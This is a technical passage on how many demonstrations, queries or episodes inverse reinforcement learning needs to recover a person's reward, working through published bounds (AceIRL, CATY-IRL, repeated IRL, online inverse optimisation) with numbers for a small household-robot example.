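where R² is the share of the variance in that feature's total that the other features can predict. The earlier figure of 11 walks for the kitchen's weight ignored overlap. It becomes 110 at R² = 0.9 and 1,100 at R² = 0.99. At R² = 1 no number is enough. The Hessian-weighted error gives no warning of this.

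A feature that hardly varies has a similar effect, but the reason it hardly varies matters. If the lamp's switch is broken and the lamp is always on, every walk earns the same amount from it, so its weight could be anything. If the switch works and the person has left the lamp on in all of 100 chances to turn it off, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence that the person turns it off less than 3% of the time. Leaving it on must then be worth at least 3.5/β more than turning it off, though the data give no upper bound.

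The variation that matters is therefore across the walks the person could plausibly take, and the recorded walks alone are a poor guide to it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same changes in the weights leave behaviour unchanged whatever the person's weights are, so an installer can find these changes before recording anything. The installer can simulate walks from a fixed starting state with any plausible weights, compute the covariance matrix of the feature totals, and look for combinations of features with zero variance. A combination with a small but positive variance is identifiable in principle, and its variance shows roughly how many walks are needed to identify it. That number does depend on the weights, so repeating the simulation with several sets of weights is worthwhile.

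When some combination of features has no variance, the learner can still recover the remaining combinations. It should then report, for example, that kitchen and cup total 0.8, and leave open how that total is divided between them.

### See every relevant state at least once

Some targets require the learner to see what the person does in every state they reach. Lazzati and Metelli calculate how many episodes this takes. Let p be the probability that an episode includes the rarest of these states at least once, and S the number of states the person reaches. The chance that n independent episodes all miss a given state is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, and adding this up over the states gives S(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the sum to δ leads to

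n ≥ ln(S/δ)/p

For S = 20, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is ln(400)/0.05, or about 120 episodes. Doubling the number of states adds only 14 episodes if p stays the same, but halving p doubles the total. The two-objective model also gives (1 − p)ⁿ at ρ = 1, apart from the factor of ½, so the coverage bound is in effect the number of episodes needed to see each of S rare but perfectly reliable actions.

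Lazzati and Metelli prove that one visit to each state is enough to recover the centroid without error if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Such a person's walks can differ only because of the starting point or chance events in the flat. If neither varies, every walk is the same, and more walks will not add any new states.

The theorem also requires episodes to have at least as many steps as there are states. The flat doesn't meet this condition, because it has 20 states and its episodes last ten steps. But the condition only ensures that p is above zero, so an installer who has measured p = 0.05 directly can still use the formula. Longer episodes raise p but take longer to record, and Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing the length H that minimizes H/p.

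One visit per state is far too few if the person is Boltzmann-rational. The corresponding theorem adds a factor of 1/ε² and another that grows as the least likely action gets rarer. If that action has a probability of 0.05, the printed formula gives about 118 million episodes for the flat at ε = 0.1. The lemmas in the proof combine to give a factor that depends on the square of the minimum probability, which would make the number larger, though a sharper inequality could probably restore the printed formula.

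Estimating the logarithm of one action's 5% probability to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 146,000 episodes if the state appears in one episode out of 20. The first check should be whether the learner has seen every relevant state at least once. If a sensor has recorded only 50 walks and the rarest relevant state appears in 5% of walks, there is an 8% chance that the learner has never seen that state, even before accounting for human error.

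### Estimate q and ρ from a pilot

To estimate q, the share of episodes that contain an informative action, researchers can compare the two objectives that are hardest to tell apart among those that would lead the robot to act differently. They compute the probability of every action in the pilot under each objective and count an action as informative if the two probabilities clearly differ.

Researchers can estimate ρ in a pilot by asking people which objective is theirs and counting how often their informative actions agree with the answer. If a share a of those actions agree, then ρ = 2a − 1. A person who can answer has already settled the question, so the pilot can use other residents or a question whose answer is already known. In either case, actions should be likely to track goals about as closely as they do in the original setting.

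One can also estimate ρ without asking, because two informative actions from different episodes point to the same objective with probability (1 + ρ²)/2. Suppose a pilot of 40 episodes contains 20 informative actions, 18 for the kitchen and two for the study. They form 190 pairs, of which 154 agree, so ρ² = 2 × 154/190 − 1 = 0.62 and ρ is about 0.79. With a split of 12 to 8, slightly fewer than half of the pairs agree and the estimate of ρ is zero.

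A small pilot leaves a wide range of plausible values for ρ. If the person has confirmed that they prefer the kitchen, and 18 of 20 actions are correct, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.37 to 0.98. With q = 0.5, the bound then gives between 5 and about 65 episodes. If only 12 of 20 are correct, the result is compatible with a ρ of 0.62, which needs about 20 episodes, and with a ρ of zero, for which no number of episodes is enough.

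When actions track the goal only weakly, estimating ρ precisely can take longer than choosing between the objectives. At ρ = 0.2, estimating ρ to within 0.05 takes about 1,500 informative actions, while the 227 episodes needed to choose between the objectives contain only about 114. A pilot can show that ρ is high. If it doesn't, looking for a better action to watch makes more sense than running a larger pilot, which would mostly confirm that the current action is a poor one.

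A learner with a full model of the person does not need q or ρ. It simulates walks under objective A and, for each walk, takes the square root of the ratio of its probability under B to its probability under A. The average of these square roots replaces the expression 1 − q(1 − √(1 − ρ²)) in the bound. This method handles walks with several informative actions and counts the absence of an action as evidence. However, its accuracy depends on the assumed β, while counting agreements in a pilot uses the person's actual behavior.

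### Correct for sensor errors and repeated habits

A sensor that misses a share m of informative actions reduces q to q(1 − m). If it instead records a share f of them as pointing the wrong way, ρ falls to ρ(1 − 2f), which is much worse. The sensor may also report informative actions that never happened. If these false reports point either way at random, they raise the apparent q and lower ρ.

| Sensor error | Episodes at q = 0.5, ρ = 0.8 | Episodes at q = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 |
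|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 57 |
| Misses 30% of informative actions | 16 | 82 |
| Gives false reports in 10% of the other episodes | 13 | 130 |
| Reads 30% of informative actions the wrong way | 87 | 437 |

A sensor should report nothing when its detection confidence is low. False reports do the most damage when the real action is rare, because they then make up nearly half of the reports the learner counts.

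Misreadings at this level are realistic. The recogniser that Rhinehart and Kitani used had information on when the user picked up or put down an object, but it identified the object correctly only 56% to 71% of the time. If every error pointed to the opposite goal, 11 episodes would become between 79 and about 1,000. The actual increase depends on which objects the recogniser confuses, because some errors, such as mistaking a mug for a plate, still point to the correct goal, the kitchen.

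A learner that doesn't account for the misreadings also becomes overconfident. With ρ = 0.8, each informative action multiplies the odds by 9, so a lead of two gives odds of 81 to 1. If the sensor reads 30% of actions the wrong way, the effective ρ is 0.32 and the true odds are only 3.8 to 1. Ignoring the misreadings doesn't change the majority vote, but a learner that stops at a set confidence level will stop far too early.

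Dependence between episodes can increase the number needed. If someone leaves the cup in the study on Monday morning, all of Monday's walks with the cup may end there. Suppose the sensor records 20 walks a day and the evidence from walks on the same day has a correlation of 0.1. For a weak link, the number of episodes needed then rises by a factor of about 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, from 227 to about 660, which takes 33 days to record. With only five walks a day, the factor is 1.4, so about 320 walks are enough, but collecting them takes 64 days. Recording more walks per day still saves time in this example, although each extra walk contributes less.

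Correlation can also ruin the pilot. If a guest sleeps in the study throughout the pilot, the person will take the cup to the kitchen every time, and ρ will look close to 1. More walks during the visit would only make that wrong estimate look more certain. A pilot spread over several weeks is safer than one of the same size from a single weekend.

### What experiments have varied

No study appears to have varied q and ρ directly and measured how many episodes a learner needs. The fivefold and twentyfold increases in episodes in the two-objective model are therefore predictions that nobody has tested on an IRL algorithm.

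The closest experiments change what the learner can see. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) simulates a drone watching a fugitive who tries to reach one cell of a 4 × 4 grid and avoid two others. Forest hides 10% to 40% of the observations, which is similar to lowering q. In a separate test without hidden steps, the drone misreads 20% to 45% of observations. It typically places a fugitive who has reached the goal in a neighbouring cell, so the noise affects the most informative observation, which is much like lowering ρ.

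Suresh and Doshi's method sums over all plausible versions of the hidden steps and uses a known model of the sensor's errors. The value lost by following the learned policy grew as more steps were hidden and as the sensor made more errors. It grew much less than with an older method that alternates between guessing the hidden steps and refitting the weights, even though both methods used the same sensor model. But every batch contained ten trajectories, so the results show how much accuracy falls for a fixed amount of data, not how many more trajectories would restore it.

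They also tested the method on a person sorting onions. From 12 recordings, with about four hidden states in each and a misreading rate of about 30%, a robot learned to sort 50 artificial onions. Of the onions it put in the bin, 92% were blemished, and it binned 77% of all the blemished ones. The older method reached 62% and 64% with the same recordings. Twelve demonstrations were probably enough because nearly every onion ends with a choice between the bin and the conveyor that reveals the person's goal, so q is close to 1. People at home make such clear choices much less often.

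Arora and colleagues come closer to showing how many episodes are needed, since their patrol experiments vary both the visible share of the patrol and the amount of demonstration. But the guards' habits stayed the same throughout, so the link between actions and goals never changed. Their theorem for partly hidden walks adds an error term for the hidden steps, which the learner fills in by sampling, and this term shrinks as the number of samples grows. The formula doesn't include the hidden share, so it would give the same required number of trajectories whether the robot saw 30% of the patrol or 70%.

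## Calculate the number when the learner can explore and ask

A learner that only watches has to wait until the person walks into the study. In the interactive setting, a robot can go there itself. At every step, the person says what they would do in the robot's place, but the robot chooses its own action. This lets it ask about states that the person never visits.

One interactive episode gives the learner ten answers and ten observed transitions. Most theorems for this setting assume that the learner starts with no map of the flat, and most of the episodes they require are for making one. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below are for ε = 1 and leave out constants and logarithms.

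### Separate the error about the person from the error about the flat

The split of the reward error into a part about the person and a part about the flat follows from the formula for feasible rewards. Write the formula once with the true values and once with the learner's estimates, using the same V and A both times. Subtracting one from the other cancels V_h(s) and leaves

reward error ≤ A_h(s, a) × (1 if the learner is wrong about whether the person ever takes a, otherwise 0) + Σ V_{h+1}(s′) × |error in the probability of s′|

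Metelli and colleagues use this form. Lindner and colleagues use the error in the action's probability instead of the 1 or 0.

At the first step of an episode in the flat, nine steps remain, so A and V can each be as large as 9 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the learner wrongly believes that the person never picks up the cup in the bedroom, its estimate of the reward for picking it up can be off by 9. If it instead believes that picking up the cup works 80% of the time when the true figure is 90%, the estimate is off by 0.1 times the difference in V between holding the cup and not holding it, or at most 0.9.

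The learner's error about the person drops to zero the first time they name the action, but its error about the flat shrinks only as 1/√n. When ε is small, the learner therefore uses nearly all of its samples to learn about the flat.

### Start with a simulator that answers any question

A generative model spares the learner the trouble of getting anywhere. For this case, Metelli and colleagues prove that the number of queries is of order

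H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

and that their uniform strategy achieves this up to logarithms, in both cases with the person's policy known. For the flat, the formula gives 80,000 × (3 + 20), or about 1.8 million queries. If actions have the same effects at every step, as they do in the flat, the learner can pool queries from different steps. This saves a factor of H and leaves 184,000.

The upper bound for the pooled version takes four steps to derive:

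1. After n queries of one state-action pair, the absolute errors in its transition probabilities add up to at most √(2b/n). Here b is log(SA/δ) plus S − 1 times a logarithmic factor.
2. An error in the transition probabilities changes the reward by up to H times as much, because V can be as large as H.
3. Rescaling the recovered rewards so that they stay between −1 and 1 can double the error.
4. The learner therefore needs 2H√(2b/n) ≤ ε, or n ≥ 8H²b/ε², for each of the SA pairs.

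The lower bound requires at least 12 steps and δ of at most 1/32, so it narrowly fails to apply to the flat. With 12-step episodes and δ = 1/32, it would apply, and the full formulas with constants would give a lower bound of 129 queries and an upper bound of about 15 million. For planning, these matching bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

The two terms in the brackets come from two kinds of hard problem. The log(1/δ) term comes from a problem where every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action that reaches the good state slightly more often and that the person never takes. The learner has to find that action to rule out rewards that favor the good state, because under those rewards the person's choice would be a mistake.

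The factor of S comes from a problem in which each action can lead to any of many states with slightly uneven probabilities. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of states, and telling them apart takes a number of samples proportional to S. The learner needs this much detail because the feasible set contains rewards for every possible V, so the estimated probabilities must be accurate enough for the hardest V. A learner concerned with only one particular V would need less detail.

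Komanduru and Honorio proved an earlier lower bound, of order S log S. Metelli and colleagues know of no other earlier one, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the first. It bounds the number of trajectories needed to pick one reward from a finite list when there are two actions, rewards depend only on the state, and trajectories start in every state equally often. The bound doesn't include the accuracy ε, so it can't help with choosing ε.

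### Explore where the reward is still uncertain

Without a simulator, the learner has to walk to the places it wants to know about. Lindner and colleagues' method, AceIRL ("Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning"), plans these walks. The simple version, AceIRL Greedy, repeats the following steps:

1. For each state, action and step h, it computes how far the estimated reward could be from the truth. With rewards between 0 and 1, this width is (H − h) × min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), where n is the number of times the learner has seen that combination and ℓ = ln(24SAHn²/δ).
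2. It adds up the widths along possible routes through the flat, using its current estimate of where actions lead.
3. It follows the route with the largest total for a set number of episodes, asking the person at every step. Finding this route is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which uncertainty takes the place of reward.
4. It updates its estimates, and stops when four times the largest total from the starting state is at most ε.

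The widths shrink slowly. In the flat, each width stays at its maximum until the learner has seen that combination of state, action and step about 187 times. If the learner could spread its visits evenly over all 800 combinations, no width would start to fall for 15,000 episodes.

The full version of AceIRL makes two changes. It chooses routes by how much uncertainty should remain after the next batch of episodes, which keeps it from using a whole batch on one uncertain area. It also ignores uncertainty that matters only to policies that are clearly bad under the current reward estimate. If the estimate rules out spending the day in the study, the learner doesn't need a precise estimate of the study's value. Each update requires solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can do.

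Lindner and colleagues prove a bound of order H⁵SA/ε² samples for both versions. For the flat, this is 8 million samples, or 800,000 ten-step episodes. They get a bound of the same order for uniform queries to a generative model, so having to walk to each state doesn't change the order of the worst-case bound.

But the published bound is too low. Zhao and colleagues found that its proof lacks an argument covering every possible V at once, the same requirement that put S into Metelli and colleagues' bound. Adding that argument multiplies the main term by S and gives H⁴S²A/ε², or 16 million episodes for the flat. Metelli and colleagues also point out that AceIRL may return a reward outside the range that the true reward is known to lie in.

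For the full version, Lindner and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how clearly the best action beats the others:

H⁴SA × (ε′/ε)² / gap²

Here ε′ is the error estimate just before the last update, and the gap is the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions across all states and steps. If the gap is 0.5 and frequent updates keep ε′ close to ε, the formula gives 3.2 million samples at any ε. Once the learner can tell the best action from the second-best in every state and step, more precision doesn't change which actions it would choose. The general formula, also as published, gives 800 million samples at ε = 0.1.

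The gap depends on which feasible reward is closest to the learner's estimate, so nobody can compute the bound before the run. A single tie also makes the gap zero. The flat has ties under the true weights, because on the last step flipping the lamp earns the same as picking up the cup. The better bound is therefore a reason to expect AceIRL to do well on clear-cut tasks, but it can't be used to set the number of episodes in advance.

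### How many samples AceIRL needed in simulation

Lindner and colleagues tested AceIRL with a simulated demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given situation. They counted the samples each method needed to bring normalised regret below 0.4, averaged over 50 random seeds. Normalised regret is the reward lost by following the learned policy, as a share of the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. This target is lenient. If the best policy in the flat earned 6 and the worst −1, a learned policy could lose almost 2.8 and still meet it.

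| Environment | Episodes per update | Uniform queries to a simulator | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Four Paths | 100 | – | – | 32,760 | 14,080 |
| Four Paths | 200 | – | – | 52,000 | 16,160 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Double Chain | 100 | – | – | 22,200 | 15,440 |
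| Double Chain | 200 | – | – | 37,200 | 20,400 |
| Chain | 1 | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 1 | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random environments | 1 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

In Four Paths, the example with the carrot and the treasure, four chains of states lead away from the start and only one ends in a reward. Full AceIRL needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration. AceIRL Greedy needed 36% more than random exploration, because it follows the most uncertain route for 50 episodes at a time without accounting for how quickly the uncertainty falls along the way.

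Both versions needed more samples on Four Paths when the learner updated every 200 episodes instead of every 50. The full version needed 50% more, which made it statistically indistinguishable from random exploration, and the greedy version needed more than twice as many. A robot that can replan every evening should therefore do so, since replanning takes only computing time.

The simulator's advantage is much larger in practice than in the worst-case theory. On Four Paths, uniform queries needed less than a fifth as many samples as full AceIRL, because a learner with a simulator can ask about the end of a chain without walking there. In the three smallest environments, the exploration method made little or no difference. The flat is probably more like these environments, because the robot can reach any room in two steps.

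These counts are in samples. One simulator-based method used exactly 2,000 samples when it updated every 100 episodes and 4,000 when it updated every 200, which suggests 20 samples per episode. At that rate, full AceIRL's 10,780 samples would be about 540 episodes. That is far below any of the bounds, but the demonstrator never varied and the target was easy to reach.

### Explore first and estimate afterwards

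Zhao and colleagues' method, Reward Learning with Exploration, doesn't steer towards uncertain rewards. It separates exploration from estimation:

1. For each step of the episode in turn, the learner works out which states and actions it can reach and runs N episodes designed to reach all of them.
2. It combines what it has found into a mixture of policies that visits every state and action reasonably often, compared with how often any single policy could.
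3. It runs K more episodes with this mixture and records the person's answers.
4. It discards some of the data so that no combination has more samples than the analysis allows for. It then estimates the transition probabilities and the person's actions, and subtracts the usual margin against overestimates from each reward.

The method recovers the reward mapping to within ε under every policy, not just along the person's own walks. The total number of episodes is of order

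H⁴SA log N_V/ε² + H²SA/(Δε)

Here log N_V is the same quantity as log N in the theorem for watched walks, and Δ is the probability of the person's rarest action. With log N_V = 20, the main term for the flat is 10,000 × 80 × 20 = 16 million episodes.

The corresponding theorem for watched walks has a main term of 400,000. The interactive number is HA = 40 times as large because the learner must recover the reward accurately everywhere, including in places the person would never go. Someone who only needs the reward along the person's usual routes does not need the extra episodes.

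If the robot follows a fixed routine instead of planning its exploration, the coverage factor from the theorem for watched walks replaces A in the formula. This factor is the average ratio of how often the policy of interest visits each state-action pair to how often the routine does. If the routine never enters the study, the factor is infinite for any policy that does. Planned exploration helps mainly by guaranteeing that the factor is at most about A, which is 4 in the flat.

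Every method needs at least order H³SA × min(S, A)/ε² episodes on some problems, which is 320,000 for the flat. The upper bound is 50 times as high because it has an extra factor of H = 10 and uses S = 20 where the lower bound uses min(S, A) = 4. Zhao and colleagues attribute min(S, A) to technicalities in their construction and leave open whether S could replace it. If it could, the lower bound would rise to 1.6 million.

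The theorem doesn't support the figure of 16 million episodes, because it holds only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. For the flat, this limit is about 4 × 10⁻²¹, and at that accuracy the formula gives about 10⁴⁸ episodes. The theorem also requires a very long exploration phase, with N = √(H⁹S⁷A⁷K) episodes per step. With K = 16 million, exploration alone would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ episodes. Exploration becomes the smaller part of the total only when ε is tiny enough to make K very large.

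The formula is still useful as a scaling law for high accuracy. It predicts that doubling the number of states quadruples the number of episodes, and that doubling the episode length multiplies that number by 16. For an actual flat, simulating the whole procedure with a made-up reward would give a far better estimate than the formula.

### Why the demonstrator adds so little

Δ appears only in the smaller term, because the learner needs to hear each action named just once. An action with probability Δ stays unnamed through n answers with probability (1 − Δ)ⁿ, so the number of answers needed grows as 1/Δ. For Δ = 0.05, the learner needs 59 answers in the same situation to have a 95% chance of hearing the action. Estimating the action's probability to within ε would take a number of answers proportional to 1/ε².

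The remaining factor of 1/ε comes from states that are hard to reach. A mistake in a state that a policy reaches with probability p changes the policy's expected total reward by at most about pH. The learner can therefore ignore states where p is below a threshold that depends on ε. Halving ε means learning about states that are half as likely to be reached, which takes twice as many episodes.

In the flat, this smaller term is 8,000/Δ. It is 8,000 episodes if the person always takes the same action, and 160,000 episodes, or 1% of the main term, if Δ = 0.05. The person's behaviour would account for most of the episodes only if Δ were below 1/2,000.

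Yes-or-no feedback removes Δ altogether, because one answer about an action settles the matter, however rare the action is. Zhao and colleagues' bound then has no demonstrator term at all. The difference is easy to see by counting answers in the flat, which has at most 200 combinations of state and step:

- If the person always takes the same action in a given state and step, and the learner knows this, 200 answers are enough.
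- If the person gives yes or no answers, 800 are enough, one for each combination of state, action and step.
- If the person names an action each time and Δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 189 answers per combination, or 38,000 in all, to hear every action at least once with 95% confidence.

The number of episodes is therefore a poor measure of the burden on the person. In the first two cases, the robot could ask its few hundred questions early and explore alone after that.

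Knowing the flat's layout reduces the number of episodes even more. Suppose the learner has a map, actions always work, and the person always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner can then plan 20 routes that together pass through every reachable state at every step. Fewer than 20 can't be enough, because all 20 states are reachable at the last step and each episode ends in only one of them. Twenty interactive episodes therefore recover the feasible set exactly, while the general formula gives 16 million.

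These theorems don't cover a person who makes mistakes. They assume that a person who takes several actions in the same situation does so because the actions are equally good, so a small Δ represents a rare choice among equally good actions. A Boltzmann-rational person would have to answer "yes" to every question about what they might do, and the feasible set is of no use for such a person anyway.

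*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a Boltzmann-rational person from the start, and has that person produce the trajectory instead of commenting on the learner's. It describes all earlier theory on sample complexity as assuming a perfectly rational demonstrator, who needs to be seen acting only once in each state. This is slightly overstated, since Lazzati and colleagues had already allowed for a suboptimal demonstrator. Villin and colleagues also use a noisy demonstrator, but let the learner choose the environment instead of the route. In both methods, the learner chooses what to ask by how much it expects to learn (see "Choose the demonstrations that teach most").

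### When there are too many states to visit

Every bound so far grows with S, so none of them is of use when the state includes a camera image. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, study linear MDPs, in which d known features determine both the reward and the transition probabilities:

p_h(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′)

The learner knows the φ's but not the μ's, which may change from step to step. If it also knows the person's policy, it can recover the feasible set with on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes. This bound depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of states, but it has two more factors of H than the best bounds for small environments.

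A linear reward does not make an environment a linear MDP. The flat's reward has six features, but its transitions need at least 20, because each of the 20 states is the certain outcome of some action. With d = 20, the formula gives 46 million episodes, far more than methods that treat the states separately need. The linear formula gives a lower number only when the environment has many states and few features. With six features and the flat's other values, the two approaches need the same number of episodes at about 35 states.

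A learner that doesn't know the person's policy must still, in the worst case, see the person's action in every state. The linear structure describes how the environment responds to actions, but it doesn't restrict what the person does in a state the learner hasn't asked about. Lazzati and colleagues later extended this result to suboptimal demonstrators. They also showed that it holds for any class of environments that includes linear MDPs, so a more flexible model of the environment doesn't remove this requirement.

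With few features, the feasible set may also be useless. If no weighting of the features ranks the person's actions above the alternatives at any step, the only feasible linear reward is zero everywhere.

### Test candidate rewards instead of recovering them all

The 2024 paper avoids the dependence on S by changing the target. Its algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one candidate reward at a time and estimates the person's shortfall under it, as in the muffin example. It estimates the person's total from recorded walks and the best possible total from separate exploration.

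In this paper, "online" means only that the learner explores. It doesn't use the recorded walks to explore, and it never asks the person a question. The method therefore suits an installer who has a fixed set of recordings and a robot that can explore while nobody is home.

The two kinds of episode have separate bounds. In the table, "few candidates" means that the number of candidates stays small compared with the size of the environment.

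| Assumption | Recorded walks | Walks for the flat | Exploration episodes | Episodes for the flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward, few candidates | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | 240,000 | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | 240,000 |
| Any reward, all candidates | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | 240,000 | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | 1.8 million |
| Linear reward, few candidates | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | 18,000 | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | 240,000 |
| Linear reward, all candidates | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | 18,000 | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | 1.8 million |

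With a linear reward, the number of recorded walks no longer depends on S, because the learner only has to estimate the person's average feature totals. In a linear MDP, the number of exploration episodes doesn't depend on S either. For small environments, the paper proves lower bounds on exploration for a single candidate and for all rewards at once. CATY-IRL matches these bounds up to logarithms, so better algorithms for small environments can reduce the constants and logarithms but not the growth with S.

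An installer who already has a map can skip exploration. The recorded walks then serve the same purpose as in Abbeel and Ng's bound, which gives 6,600 walks at ε = 1 with all constants included.

The installer sets a threshold ε, and the learner keeps the candidates whose estimated shortfall is no greater than ε. It keeps every feasible reward with high probability, and every reward it keeps has a true shortfall of at most 2ε. In the flat, with ε = 1, the learner could keep a reward under which the person loses 2 out of a possible 10 per episode. This is accurate enough to reject the idea that the person hates the kitchen, but not to choose between the kitchen and a room they like almost as much.

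Lazzati and colleagues' 2025 version obtains the same rates when the person is suboptimal by an amount in a known range. It also covers a learner that has only a fixed set of data about the environment and can't explore. The number of episodes is then of order

H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε² d_min)

where d_min reflects how well the data cover the environment, through the probability of the rarest state-action pair they can contain. If that pair appears at its step in 1% of episodes, the formula gives 69 million for the flat, compared with 1.8 million for a learner that can explore. Letting the robot walk to the rare places itself therefore reduces the bound by a factor of almost 40.

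## Count mistakes when each episode is a new task

A helper robot in the flat may have to tidy up on Monday and prepare the study for a guest on Tuesday, but the person's dislike of clutter stays the same. A learner that carries such preferences from one job to the next should need correcting less and less often.

Amin and colleagues study repeated IRL, where each episode is a new task, and they count only the learner's mistakes. The person's reward in each task is a known task reward R plus an unknown reward θ that stays the same across tasks.

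### Why varied tasks remove ambiguity

When a potential-shaping term is written as a reward for state-action pairs, it depends on the transition probabilities, so a new layout can expose it. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if their difference is the same in every state.

To see why, suppose two rewards θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and a task has R = −θ′. A person whose standing reward is θ′ then gets zero in every state and has no preference among them, while a person whose standing reward is θ still prefers some state to another and will move to it if the task allows. The learner can remove the remaining constant by setting the reward of one reference state to zero.

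If the tasks never vary, the ambiguity remains but does no harm, because the learner can copy the first demonstration.

### Bisect the weights when the learner sets the tasks

Suppose only the cup's weight is unknown, and it lies between −1 and 1. The learner can attach a known penalty to carrying the cup and see whether the person still carries it. If the true weight is 0.3, the person carries the cup when the penalty is 0, leaves it when the penalty is 0.5, and carries it when the penalty is 0.25. These choices place the weight between 0.25 and 0.5.

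Each demonstration halves the interval, so its width after n demonstrations is 2/2ⁿ. The width is 0.0156 after seven demonstrations and 0.0078 after eight, so getting below 0.01 takes eight. Those eight narrow the weight to between 0.297 and 0.305. Ten times the accuracy would take three or four more demonstrations.

Amin and colleagues do this for every state at once. In their tasks, the person can either stay in the current state or move to the reference state, and each state has its own known penalty. A demonstration covers the whole policy, so in the flat it shows the person's choice in all 19 states other than the reference. The number of demonstrations is therefore of order log(1/ε), however many states there are. If each demonstration were a single walk from one starting state, the eight demonstrations would become 8 × 19 = 152.

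Bisection relies on perfect choices, because one wrong answer permanently excludes the true weight. But by design, it makes the options more and more alike. In the eighth question above, they differ by only 0.0047, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 would answer correctly 51% of the time.

### Shrink an ellipsoid when the tasks come from outside

The learner usually can't choose the tasks, which come from the person's life. With one unknown weight, it can still act on the midpoint of its interval and halve the interval after each mistake. If a mistake is a loss of more than 0.1, mistakes can happen only while the interval is longer than 0.2, so the learner makes at most four, even over a million tasks.

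With several weights, the interval becomes an ellipsoid:

1. The learner starts with an ellipsoid that contains all possible weights, and proposes the policy that is best under the weights at its centre.
2. If the person finds the proposal more than ε worse than their own policy, they demonstrate their policy. The demonstrated policy is better under the true weights, although it looked no better under the centre's weights.
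3. This rules out one half of the ellipsoid. The learner encloses the other half in the smallest possible new ellipsoid and continues from its centre.

Half an ellipsoid fits badly into a new one, so the volume shrinks by much less than half. The guaranteed factor is exp(−1/(2(d + 1))), or a 7% reduction per mistake for d = 6. The ellipsoid always keeps a small region around the true weights, which limits the number of reductions. Amin and colleagues obtain

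mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

For d = 6 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 385 mistakes. But the theorem divides the flat's total reward by Hd = 60, so ε = 0.1 would let the robot lose 6 per episode. A tolerance of 1 in total reward corresponds to ε = 1/60, which gives at most 535 mistakes. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 raises the bound only to 729.

No learner can do better than order d log(1/ε) in the worst case. In the proof, each task concerns a single weight and places the deciding cost in the middle of the range still possible for that weight. The learner has an even chance of being wrong, so it makes about d/2 mistakes in each pass through the weights. Each pass halves the ranges, and about log₂(1/ε) passes are needed. For the flat at a tolerance of 1, this gives roughly 18 mistakes. Bisection with chosen tasks avoids the factor of d because one demonstration can narrow the range for every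 weight.

A learner can stop making mistakes without having found θ, because the tasks may never have tested some of the weights. Amin and colleagues show that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the centre is within ε of θ in every weight. But the learner can't ensure that it reaches that point when someone else picks the tasks.

The analysis also covers demonstrations that consist of single walks. The person watches the robot and, when it takes an action more than ε worse than the best one, demonstrates a walk from that state, because a walk from the usual starting point might never reach it. A single walk is an unreliable guide to the policy because it is partly random, so the learner collects a batch of mistakes before each update. With a separate reward for each of the flat's 20 states, the printed formula gives batches of 38 mistakes at ε = 0.1 and 3,903 at ε = 0.01.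 With single walks, the total number of mistakes grows as 1/ε², up to logarithms.

### Recommend from a changing menu

Sometimes each episode is a single choice from a set of options that changes between episodes. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, give the example of a medical resident learning from an attending physician. Each patient has a set of possible treatments. The resident recommends one and then sees which one the physician picks, but doesn't learn why or how much worse the recommendation was. Researchers call this problem online inverse linear optimisation, "linear" because an option's value is a weighted sum of its features.

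Regret here is the value lost, measured by the physician's hidden weights, when the recommendations are followed instead of the physician's choices. Errors in the estimated weights that never change a recommendation do not add to regret. Oki and Sakaue (2026) defend this measure in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, arguing that choices carry no information about such errors.

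*Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) presents an update that is easy to implement. After each round, the learner adds the features of the chosen option, minus those of its recommendation, to a running total. To get its next weights, it multiplies this total by the inverse of a matrix that records which directions earlier corrections covered. If the recommendation matches the choice, nothing changes.

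The regret of this method grows as d log T over T rounds. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) reaches the same rate and explains how an older method was shown to achieve it, using an argument much like the ellipsoid proof. Losses below 1/T add up to at most 1, so they can be ignored. Each larger loss removes a constant fraction of the volume of possible weights, and the volume can shrink only by a factor of about T^d before all losses are small.

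Cai and colleagues object that even logarithmic regret grows without limit, so a resident's total regret keeps growing over a long enough career. A bound that doesn't depend on T limits the total harm. Such bounds existed before 2026, but they either grew exponentially with d or needed extra assumptions. Oki and Sakaue then proved a bound of order d log d for a special class of menus, including those where the person picks a fixed number of items. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) proves a bound of order d for any menu, but its method can be very slow.

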